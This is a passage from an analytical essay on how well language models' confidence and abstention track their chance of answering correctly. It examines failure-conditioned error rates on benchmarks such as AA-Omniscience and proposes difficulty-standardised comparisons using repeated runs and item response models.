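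Answer options also make questions easier, so some of that change comes from difficulty. A rough check is to compare different tests on which a model had similar accuracy. Llama 3 70B got 45% right on FaVIQ, a moderately hard set of open-ended questions, and abstained on 4.8%. On SimpleQA with options, it got 56% right and abstained on 0.25%. Its accuracy was only a little higher, but it abstained about a nineteenth as often, so format probably has a large effect apart from difficulty.

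### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model's lower confidence on questions it gets wrong may reflect self-knowledge or only an ability to recognize hard questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely a model's confidence follows a problem's difficulty for other models. The study used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each of eight models, it defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got the problem wrong.

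The signals that best tracked difficulty came from the model's behaviour. Researchers reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often the model's answers disagreed. The rate of disagreement had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC, compared with 0.39 and 0.29 for stated percentage confidence.

Confidence fell as difficulty rose, even on problems the model had solved. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that three quarters of the reference models failed, but on seven rewordings of it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. Across all problems that models had solved, instability correlated with difficulty for other models (0.49). A model's measured confidence therefore partly reflects properties of the problem that also matter for other models.

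On problems the model got wrong, the correlation between confidence and difficulty was only 0.18. Failed problems tend to be hard, so their difficulty varies less, which could lower the correlation even if confidence still tracks difficulty. But a failure-conditioned error rate uses only these problems, where confidence is least correlated with difficulty.

These results show that confidence contains information about difficulty, but they don't show whether it contains anything else. To find out, researchers can compare two models on the same question. If each model's confidence also contains information about that model, the one that predicts it can answer should do better than the one that predicts it can't.

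In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared the confidence and performance of 20 models on six benchmarks, asking each model before every attempt to say yes or no to whether it would succeed. For one benchmark, SQuAD, they removed the reading passages so that models had to rely on memory. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models disagreed, their answers barely predicted which would do better. On SQuAD, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.04, and it disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy.

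In mathematics, the link persisted between models of equal accuracy, but only when a reasoning model was paired with one that hadn't been trained to reason. Reasoning models had often worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it, which may explain this apparent exception.

Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's own judgment predicts its success better than the pooled judgments of all the models. They asked one representative model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the same yes-or-no question 20 times. The pooled judgments predicted success better in six of seven comparisons and about equally well in the other. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the pool, and Claude 3 Haiku's had 0.62, compared with 0.75. In Nelson and colleagues' 1986 experiment, by contrast, people's own feelings predicted their recognition better than other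 people's feelings did.

Pooling gives the group an advantage because the errors of individual models partly cancel out. A yes-or-no answer also hides small differences in confidence. The method found almost no private knowledge in the models, but for these reasons it may have missed some.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training models to predict success. Llama 3 70B learned to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, an unrelated model trained to predict Llama 3's correctness, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama 3 answered about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done just as well, and the comparison could hardly have detected any private knowledge Llama 3 had of its own ability.

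Their second test is more informative because it reports AUROC, which doesn't reward a constant prediction. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models and then had it judge new answers. Its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B's answers was 0.87, compared with 0.71 when Gemma judged them itself. Training on Gemma's graded answers alone gave 0.81, so the other models' answers helped. However, Gemma wasn't trained to judge its own answers and might have done better if it had been.

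The best evidence of private information comes from models that find objects in images. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, asked models to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. A simple formula predicted the box from the model's internal state just before it wrote the coordinates. A large mismatch between the predicted and written boxes suggested that the model had boxed the wrong object. When one model boxed the right object and another boxed the wrong one in the same image, the mismatch identified the wrong box 61% of the time. A signal that reflected only difficulty would do so 50% of the time.

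The effect is modest, and the researchers ran this analysis after seeing their main results. They also read the signal from inside the model, so the result doesn't show that a model can report what it knows. Still, a model may contain information about its own errors even when its stated confidence reveals little of it.

### Whether the effect shrinks in stronger models

In these experiments, stated confidence generally changes less than the chance of success, whether difficulty comes from a life table, a school level or a choice of test. GPT-4o's answer-free estimates on factual questions are an exception. The LifeEval slopes suggest that the problem is smaller in models trained to reason. Michael and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but it fits this pattern better than that label implies. It got 97% of logic questions from a law school admission test right, level with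 the best reasoning models, while the other chat models got 29% to 38%.

Larger size and newer release helped less reliably. On LifeEval, the slope was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for the much larger 70B version. Claude Sonnet 4 had a steeper slope than the older Sonnet 3.7. In another part of the study, researchers told models that they had previously given certain answers and asked how confident they were in them. Of those answers, 52% were right, but average confidence was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

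Outside LifeEval, stronger models often look better calibrated just because they get more questions right. On open-ended SimpleQA questions, Chhikara reports an expected calibration error of 0.45 for GPT-4o, which got 35% right, and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 6% right. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, their average confidence was about 80% and 85%, respectively. Accuracy would then account for about 30 points of the 35-point gap in calibration error, and GPT-4o's lower confidence for only 5.

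The same thing happened on the law school questions. GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, and o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15, although their average confidence differed by only 4 points.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging the age of an answer's author. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and the correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88% and hardly varied. This is one narrow and unusual task, but it shows that some 2026 models can still give nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

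## Published benchmark results

Artificial Analysis has published accuracy and failure-conditioned error rates for hundreds of model versions on AA-Omniscience. Strong and weak models have about the same failure-conditioned error rate on average, and models with equal accuracy can be more than 50 points apart on this measure. But when a single model spends longer reasoning, its accuracy and its failure-conditioned error rate usually rise together.

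### How AA-Omniscience makes and grades its questions

Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the original 6,000 questions from official documentation and other well-known sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated process rewrites ambiguous questions and discards those it can't repair. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also applies the difficulty filter mentioned earlier, which tests each question on leading models. Jackson and colleagues warn that relying on GPT-5 throughout could favour models from the same family.

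The prompt encourages models to abstain when unsure and asks for only the answer, without an explanation. Grading is strict about precision. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, the grader marks "1.5" wrong, so a partly correct answer scores worse than an abstention. If a model replies that it doesn't know and then names two possible answers, the grader counts the reply as an abstention, even if one of them is right.

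Most models answer even when they don't know the answer. Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues first tested, the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%. A model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth on the net score.

### Accuracy and the failure-conditioned error rate

In March 2026, the leaderboard run by Jackson and colleagues gave both figures for 254 settings, where a setting is one model at one level of reasoning. All of them faced the original 6,000 questions. This table groups them by accuracy and adds the total error rate, which is the failure-conditioned rate multiplied by the share of questions the model failed:

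| Accuracy | Settings | Average failure-conditioned rate | Lowest and highest rate | Average total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 26 | 80% | 32% and 99% | 75% |
| 10% to 20% | 117 | 79% | 25% and 97% | 67% |
| 20% to 30% | 76 | 76% | 29% and 95% | 58% |
| 30% to 40% | 20 | 75% | 47% and 95% | 48% |
| Over 40% | 15 | 74% | 46% and 92% | 40% |

The average failure-conditioned rate falls by 6 points from the weakest group to the strongest, while rates within each group differ by 46 points or more. We can therefore infer very little about a model's failure-conditioned rate from its accuracy. The total error rate falls by 35 points, but mostly because stronger models fail on fewer questions. If every model gave wrong answers on 76% of its failures, the total error rate would fall almost as much.

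The rates are also much too high for near misses to explain. In the earlier calculation, a model that knew its own chances and answered only when they were better than even had a rate of 25% at 34% accuracy. Real models with 30% to 40% accuracy averaged 75%. Such a model would be right more often than wrong when it answered, but only 16 of the 254 settings gave more right answers than wrong ones. In nearly all the others, the model must have overrated its chances or answered despite knowing it was probably wrong. We can't tell which, because the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer.

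An older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024), found a clearer trend across successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Because training also changed, this trend is hard to attribute to ability. Some of the early responses counted as avoidance also never addressed the question, so they weren't admissions of ignorance.

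### The same model with more reasoning

Comparing settings of one model removes most differences in training. Eleven models on the March 2026 leaderboard have results for at least two levels of reasoning effort, leaving out the "minimal" and non-reasoning settings. In all eleven, the failure-conditioned rate was higher at the highest level than at the lowest. Six of them are:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Failure-conditioned rate |
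|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low to high | 37% to 41% | 76% to 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium to high | 22% to 24% | 42% to 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium to extra high | 38% to 44% | 61% to 80% |
| gpt-oss-120B | low to high | 16% to 22% | 78% to 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low to high | 47% to 56% | 85% to 91% |
| Nova 2.0 Omni | low to medium | 18% to 18% | 84% to 92% |

If extra reasoning makes a model more able and its answering threshold stays the same, theory predicts a rise in the rate, but a smaller one than this. In the earlier calculation, the rate rose by about one point for each point of accuracy. Over the eleven models, accuracy rose by 3 points on average and the rate by 9. Nova 2.0 Omni's rate rose by 8 points although its accuracy fell slightly. Longer reasoning probably also makes models answer more readily, perhaps because it raises their confidence in their guesses.

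Turning reasoning on has no consistent effect on the rate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 41% to 46% and its rate fell from 75% to 60%, while GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 21% to 27% and its rate rose from 66% to 95%. Evidently, a developer's training can outweigh any effect of ability on the rate.

### Models with nearly equal accuracy

Pairs of models with the same accuracy show how much of the rate is unrelated to ability. OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA provides one such pair. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on people, places and other entities and sorts the replies into correct, wrong and abstained, provides another. The leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues provides a third.

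| Test | Model | Accuracy | Total error rate | Failure-conditioned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 59% | 96% |
| KGHaluBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 30% | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |

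The gaps are 66, 47 and 41 points. Neither accuracy nor the mix of questions can explain them, since both models in each pair took the same test and failed about the same number of items. The models could have failed different items, but that would need to have an enormous effect to produce gaps this size.

Accuracy understates the ability of a model that abstains. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions and might have answered some of them correctly. If it had scored 24% when forced to answer every question, matching o4-mini's accuracy, it would have been right on only about 4% of the questions it skipped, so its abstentions would have been very well placed. If it had scored 35%, a quarter of its abstentions would have withheld a correct answer. OpenAI's figures don't include a forced-answer run, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

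If the two models know about the same amount, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained selectively rather than at random. It attempted 48% of the questions and answered 22% of the full set correctly. Had o4-mini abstained at random until it attempted the same share, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%. gpt-5-thinking-mini could have selected questions by sensing its own knowledge or by recognizing obscure questions.

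A model that often abstains on one test may rarely abstain on another. In *KGHaluBench*, gpt-oss-20B abstained on 56% of the questions. On AA-Omniscience, it abstained or gave a partial answer on only 5% at high reasoning effort and 12% at low effort. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained less than gpt-oss-20B in *KGHaluBench*, on about half of the questions, and at most settings they were roughly as cautious on AA-Omniscience. The two tests differ in their questions, prompts and grading, and any of these differences could explain the change in gpt-oss-20B's results.

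### One comparison, several winners

Jackson and colleagues single out Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, as an example of low knowledge with high reliability. GPT-5 at high effort was one of the two most accurate models they tested. The first two rows below are their figures, and the rest follow from them:

| Score | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16% | 39% | GPT-5 |
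| Failure-conditioned error rate | 26% | 81% | Haiku |
| Total error rate | 22% | 49% | Haiku |
| Attempted accuracy | 42% | 44% | GPT-5 |
| Net score | −6 | −10 | Haiku |
| Net score with a half-point penalty | +5 | +14 | GPT-5 |

The two models are about equally likely to be right when they answer, and differ mainly in how often they answer. Which one scores higher therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. GPT-5 scores higher when the penalty is below about 0.8 points, and Haiku when it is above that. Jackson and colleagues suggest a half-point penalty for a future version, which would move GPT-5 ahead of Haiku.

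Haiku's low accuracy doesn't explain its low rate. In March 2026, settings with 10% to 20% accuracy had an average rate of 79%, while Haiku's two settings had rates of 25% and 26%. Jackson and colleagues briefly make the fairer comparison when they call Haiku more reliable than gpt-oss-120B, a model of similar accuracy.

### Low rates at both ends of the scale

In December 2026, the lowest rates belong to two very different kinds of model. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which belong to Google's newest family, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and fails 21%, for a failure-conditioned rate of about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.)

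The Gemini 4 results disprove the claim that this metric always penalizes capable models. They are still compatible with the prediction that the rate rises with ability at a fixed confidence threshold, because Gemini 4 may have a much higher threshold than other models. In the earlier calculation, a model at ability 2 had a rate of 86% if it answered whenever it was more than 50% confident, and 4% if it required 90% confidence. The higher threshold also lowered its accuracy from 84% to about 40%.

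Gemini 4 Carbon also seems either to lose accuracy through caution or to know less than Fable 5.2. It isn't among the three settings with the highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With its rate of 4%, it would have beaten that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so its accuracy must be at least 13 points below Fable 5.2's. A forced-answer run would show how much of that gap is due to knowledge and how much to caution.

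Fable 5.2's rate of 57% could be compatible with excellent self-knowledge, even though it looks mediocre beside 4%. In the graded calculation, a model with perfect knowledge of its own chances, a 50% threshold and 79% accuracy would have a rate of about 79%, well above Fable 5.2's. The comparison is only rough because the real test has a different spread of difficulty. Still, near misses could in principle account for all of Fable 5.2's wrong answers, which was impossible for the typical model in March.

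For the smallest models, a low rate may mean only that they rarely answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, with a rate of 1% on the original questions. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0%. Not all small models behave this way, however. In March, Gemma 3 4B had the highest rate of any setting, 99%, and an accuracy of 8%.

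Published rates for some models have also shifted. The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the model came out, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63.6% in September. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported 50%, but the August leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues listed 61% accuracy and a net score of 37 at maximum effort, which imply a rate of about 62%. The figures may come from different settings or repeated runs. Either way, a gap of around 10 points between two models' rates published on different dates is weak evidence of a real difference.

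Some of the answers credited to Fable 5 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes messages flagged as unsafe to Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

### What happens when easy questions are removed

Removing questions that every model answers correctly can't change anyone's failure-conditioned rate, because the rate counts only failures. Take the invented model from the start, with 500 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 300 abstentions. If we delete 250 questions that all models get right, its scores change as follows:

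| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 33% |
| Total error rate | 20% | 27% |
| Net score | +30 | +7 |
| Failure-conditioned error rate | 40% | 40% |

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company filtered out saturated questions, dropped the 600 it had made public, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing scores between the versions directly. Because it made all these changes at once, we can't use the two versions to test the arithmetic above on real models. We could have if it had only deleted questions that every model got right, because any change in a model's failure-conditioned rate would then have been due to chance or a change in grading.

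Artificial Analysis reports that most models have lower net scores on the new version, which fits the removal of easy questions. The failure-conditioned rate could have risen or fallen. Correcting faulty answer keys should lower it most for strong models, since faulty keys make up a larger share of their failures. If "saturated" includes questions that only the leading models always get right, dropping them also removes some of the weaker models' failures. A clean experiment would compare each model's answers on the questions that both versions share, graded the same way.

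### Questions chosen because models failed them

Selecting hard questions distorts calibration scores far more than the failure-conditioned rate. A model that answers 1,000 candidate questions, always with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. On a test built from the 200 it got wrong, the same model has zero accuracy and is overconfident by 80 percentage points.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, keeping questions that leading models had failed. The models they tested got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 70%. Those models were probably overconfident on hard questions in general, but the filter removed questions on which their confidence would have been justified. The result therefore doesn't measure how overconfident they were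 on questions that weren't selected this way.

Newer models will look less overconfident on this test even if their confidence never changes. Overconfidence can't exceed 100 minus accuracy, so a model with 5% accuracy can be up to 95 points overconfident. Claude Opus 5 got 53% right, according to The Decoder, so it can be at most 47 points overconfident. The test's filter selected questions that other models had failed, so it also affects newer models less.

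Filtering out questions a model answers correctly distorts the failure-conditioned rate less. Suppose a model answers 120 of 1,000 candidate questions wrongly and abstains on 80, so wrong answers make up 60% of its failures. A test made only of those 200 questions would give it the same rate, apart from random variation between attempts. This is true only for the model used as the filter. Of another model's failures, the test keeps only those shared with the filter model, and these include many caused by misleading questions and faulty answer keys. AA-Omniscience filters with models from several laboratories, so the effect on any one model's rate is hard to predict.

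### The case for the metric

A developer can't improve the rate by citing a test full of questions that everyone can answer, which is an advantage over accuracy and the total error rate. The rate also measures something that accuracy misses, as the pairs with equal accuracy show.

When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, they argued that scoring only correct answers encourages developers to train models that always guess. They accept guessing in work such as coding, where a failed attempt can still be useful, but say a model should never make up facts. In their paper, they add that a small model with a low rate may be a good choice when it can search the web, because it can look up what it doesn't know.

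Their labels of higher and lower reliability are relative to the models they tested, and they warn that the labels "should not be assumed to generalize" to question sets of different difficulty. A leaderboard that ranks models by this rate omits that warning.

The rate also counts toward version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the failure-conditioned rate has a weight of 5%. Combining them limits the reward for abstaining on every question, because a model that did so would get the full 5 points for its rate but none of the 10 for accuracy.

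But the second component is much more sensitive for strong models. Suppose a model replaces wrong answers with abstentions on 1% of all questions. If its accuracy is 79%, its failure-conditioned rate falls by 4.8 points and its index score rises by 0.24 points. If its accuracy is 16%, the rate falls by 1.2 points and the score rises by 0.06, a quarter as much.

The combination can even reward a strong model for withholding answers it knows. A model with Fable 5.2's approximate results on 1,000 questions would have 790 right answers, 120 wrong answers and 90 abstentions or partial answers. The two components would give it 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 index points. If it abstained on 40 of the questions it got right, its accuracy would fall to 75% and its rate to 48%, and it would get 7.50 + 2.60 = 10.10 points. That is a gain of only 0.06 points, whereas abstaining on half of its mistakes would add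 1.4.

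## Estimating calibration with difficulty held constant

To compare two models fairly, we have to hold something constant. We could use the same questions, the questions both fail, or questions that each has the same chance of answering correctly. Only the third option lets us compare their answering policies, meaning how a model's chance of being right affects whether it answers or abstains.

### What to hold constant

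Leaderboards already give every model the same questions, but a question can be harder for one model than for another. Suppose a weaker model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and a stronger one has a 70% chance. If both answer only when their chance is above 50%, the weaker model abstains, while the stronger one answers and is wrong 30% of the time. They behave differently even though they follow the same policy. Someone choosing a model for a known set of questions should still compare total error rates on those questions, since a false answer does the same harm whatever policy produced it.

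Keeping only the questions that both models fail, on the grounds that neither knew the answer, doesn't ensure that both had the same chance of getting them right. If the two models' errors are independent, both fail the question above in 21% of forced-answer runs. When abstention is allowed, the weaker model abstains in all of those cases and the stronger one gives a wrong answer in all of them.

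Keeping only the items that both models failed can even widen the gap between their attempt rates. In the earlier graded calculation, models at abilities 0 and 1 attempted 33% and 67% of the items they failed in a forced-answer run. On the items that both failed, they attempted 15% and 57%. Shared failures are harder on average, and the extra difficulty raises the weaker model's abstention rate more than the stronger model's.

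We can instead hold the chance of success constant. For example, we can compare the weaker and stronger models, each on the questions it has a 50% chance of getting right. Two models with the same policy then answer equally often at each chance of success, however much they know. But they are tested on different questions, which may differ in topic or in how misleading they are.

We have to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the models' actual performance. Matching questions on the models' stated confidence would hide any overconfidence. A model that states 80% confidence on questions it gets right half the time might appear to have a cautious 80% threshold when its real threshold is 50%.

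### Testing each model with and without abstention

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask each model every question many times without letting it abstain. The share of right answers estimates its chance of success on that question.
2. Ask the same questions in separate sessions with abstention allowed, using the same prompt for both models.
3. For each model, relate how often it answers to its chance of success.
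4. Average the results for both models over one common difficulty mix.

For the third step, we can group the questions by chance of success or fit a curve such as this one:

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (p − t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the chance at which the model answers half the time, and s is how sharply it switches from abstaining to answering. (The Refusal Index, another proposed score, instead sums up in one number how closely refusals follow the chance of error.)

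Kumaran and colleagues came closest to this procedure in their study of GPT-4o. They fitted a similar curve to the model's confidence from a single forced-answer run and found that, near the threshold, 10 extra points of confidence made the model about 12 points more likely to answer. They also ran each question 20 times with the answer options in different orders and measured difficulty by the share of right answers, which is GPT-4o's own chance of success.

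This measure predicted abstention much less well than confidence did, so GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence more closely than its real chance of being right. Shuffling may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o decided whether to abstain after seeing the options in one order, while its chance of success is an average over many orders.

An answering curve describes a model under one particular prompt, because the wording of the prompt in the second step strongly affects how often the model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising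 the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

Moon's results also show why we need the forced-answer run. With the extra line and a 50% threshold, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. Its abstentions alone would have suggested that it knew almost none of the answers.

It would take fewer resources to ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, then use other questions with known answers to convert that figure into a chance of success. Moon tried this and found that the conversion didn't always work on a new test. With a conversion based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models answered questions from another set, PopQA, only if their converted chance exceeded 75%. They scored worse than if they had abstained on everything.

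### A worked example

Suppose two models follow the same policy. They answer 10% of the time when their chance of success is 10%, 50% of the time when it is 50%, and 95% of the time when it is 90%. Both take the same 1,000-item test, but the weaker model has a 10% chance of success on most items and the stronger one has a 90% chance on most.

| Chance of success | Share answered | Weaker model: items / wrong / abstained | Stronger model: items / wrong / abstained |
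|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 600 / 54 / 540 | 100 / 9 / 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 300 / 75 / 150 | 300 / 75 / 150 |
| 90% | 95% | 100 / 9.5 / 5 | 600 / 57 / 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 / 138.5 / 695 | 1,000 / 141 / 270 |

The failure-conditioned error rate is 138.5 / 833.5, or 17%, for the weaker model and 141 / 411, or 34%, for the stronger one. The two models give almost the same number of wrong answers, but the stronger model's rate is twice as high because there are far fewer items on which it should abstain.

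To remove the effect of the difficulty mix, we apply each model's behaviour at each chance of success to the same mix:

standardised rate = Σ (m × wrong share) / Σ (m × (wrong share + abstained share))

Here m is the number of items in the common mix at each chance of success, and the shares are the proportions of those items that the model answers wrongly or abstains on. With a common mix of 350, 300 and 350 items, both models have a rate of 22%. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

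The table assumes that whether a model answers does not depend on whether that particular answer would be right. With real data, we should count the wrong answers in each group instead of calculating them from the chance of success. A model that had a 50% chance on each of 300 items but answered only when it was right would give no wrong answers.

The choice of common mix can affect which model looks better. Suppose a third model tracks its own chances less well, answering 30%, 50% and 70% of the time at the same three chances:

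| Items at 10% / 50% / 90% | First two models | Third model |
|---|---|---|
| 600 / 300 / 100 | 17% | 29% |
| 350 / 300 / 350 | 22% | 28% |
| 100 / 300 / 600 | 34% | 26% |

The third model looks worse on the first two mixes and better on the last one, where it abstains on many questions it could have answered. So we need to compare how often each model answers at each chance of success, as well as the average. We can't make this comparison at any chance of success where one of the models has very few items.

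### Errors in the estimated chances

One forced-answer run per question isn't enough to hold difficulty constant. In the example, questions that the weaker model fails once have an average chance of success of 20%, compared with 46% for the stronger model. On the questions each had failed once, the weaker model would answer 20% and the stronger one 47%, although their policies are identical.

More runs per question give a better estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, but the estimate improves slowly. When the true chance is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five runs and 11 with 20. If the true chance is 30%, the model will get the question wrong in all five runs 17% of the time. If it then chooses to answer that question, it will seem to be guessing at something it can't answer.

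This is the same regression to the mean that complicates human confidence studies, and splitting the data helps here too. We can sort the questions into groups using half of the runs, then use the other half to measure the model's chance of success on each group.

Repeated runs don't correct for wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of the stronger model's 100 low-chance items have a wrong key, and the model knows the true answer to all 30. It will answer all of these and 10% of the other 70, so its answer rate in that group will be 37% instead of 10%. The weaker model has 600 items in its low-chance group, so the same 30 would raise its rate only from 10% to about 15%.

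A model's preferred answer can also change between the two kinds of run. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, its top choice among the other options matched its forced-run answer in 82% of cases. In the rest, the forced answer is weaker evidence of which answer the model was considering when it decided whether to abstain.

Graders also add errors. Without the extra line, about 13% of the replies in Moon's study declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the main grader judged another 8% to be abstentions based on their content. A rule that looks for phrases such as "I abstain" at the start of a reply would miss that second group.

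### Item response models of answering and abstaining

Twenty forced-answer runs take a lot of compute on a large test, and leaderboards rarely publish even one. Item response models can produce an estimate with less compute because they pool information across questions and models. Once we know a model's ability and an item's difficulty, the Rasch formula gives the probability that the model answers the item correctly.

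Without a forced-answer run, we have to decide how to treat abstentions when estimating ability. According to *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, most international studies of students treat omitted answers as either wrong or missing. Both choices can mislead. In the worked example, the weaker model would get 30% of the items right if it had to answer them all. Its accuracy is 17% if we count abstentions as wrong and 55% if we leave them out.

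Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed fitting a second item response model at the same time, for whether a person answers. Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found in simulations that ignoring the reasons for omissions made the estimates significantly less accurate, and that adding the second model largely solved the problem.

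Tree models describe answering as two decisions in sequence. The test-taker first answers or skips, and an answer is then right or wrong:

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(willingness − reluctance)))

P(right, if answered) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Willingness is the test-taker's tendency to answer, and reluctance is the item's tendency to make people skip it. If willingness exceeds reluctance by 1 and ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 73% chance of answering and a 50% chance of being correct if they answer. Overall, they answer correctly 36.5% of the time, answer wrongly 36.5% and skip 27%. *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) showed that standard statistical software can fit such models, including versions with a certainty rating for each answer.

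*A Problem that Shouldn’t be Skipped* (2025) fitted trees to 3,795 children's answers in an online game about number series. Children gained coins for right answers, lost them for wrong ones and kept the same number when they skipped. Skipping was a separate trait from accuracy, although children who skipped more often tended to be less accurate. Debeer, Janssen and De Boeck (2017), in *Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees*, found the same tendency among students in Argentina who took a reading test.

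We should expect less able test-takers to skip more, because they face more questions on which they have a poor chance. For the same reason, willingness doesn't measure honesty. To compare policies, we can make answering depend on the chance of success:

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty − c)))

Under the Rasch model, ability minus difficulty is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant c therefore sets the answering threshold, with c = 0 meaning 50%, and s is how sharply the model switches between abstaining and answering. Expanding the brackets gives a willingness of s × (ability − c) in the tree model, so willingness rises with ability even if the policy stays the same. With s = 1 and c = 0, models with abilities 0 and 2 have willingness 0 and 2. They answer an item of difficulty 0 in 50% and 88% of cases, matching their chances of getting it right. A fair comparison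 of their policies therefore uses s and c.

These models can still miss the kind of self-knowledge we most want to measure, where a language model abstains because it detects that a particular answer is wrong. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* separates omissions that depend on a person's general tendency to omit from those that depend on the answer the person would have given. The model by Holman and Glas deals with the first kind, but these abstentions are the second kind. We can observe the withheld answers only in a forced-answer run.

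### Using probabilities and many models

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) extends the two-parameter model to accept fractional scores for forced answers, as well as right or wrong. If a language model gives the right option a probability of 0.7, the method treats this as 0.7 of a success. It can also use counts, such as 14 right answers in 20 runs, so it can put language models on the same scale whether or not their probabilities are available.

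Fractions carry more information than single right-or-wrong answers. In simulations that started with 100 models with only right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding a few right-or-wrong models to a group with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

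Takayama and Shimizu also applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using data on 6,544 entries from two leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded probabilities, and the other recorded whether the model's most likely answer was right. For the 22 models on both, ability estimates tended to be higher on the second leaderboard. Much of the difference comes from how the two leaderboards score answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% is right every time if it always picks the most likely option, but only 60% of the time if it samples answers according to their probabilities. The forced-answer and abstention runs should therefore use the same method of choosing answers.

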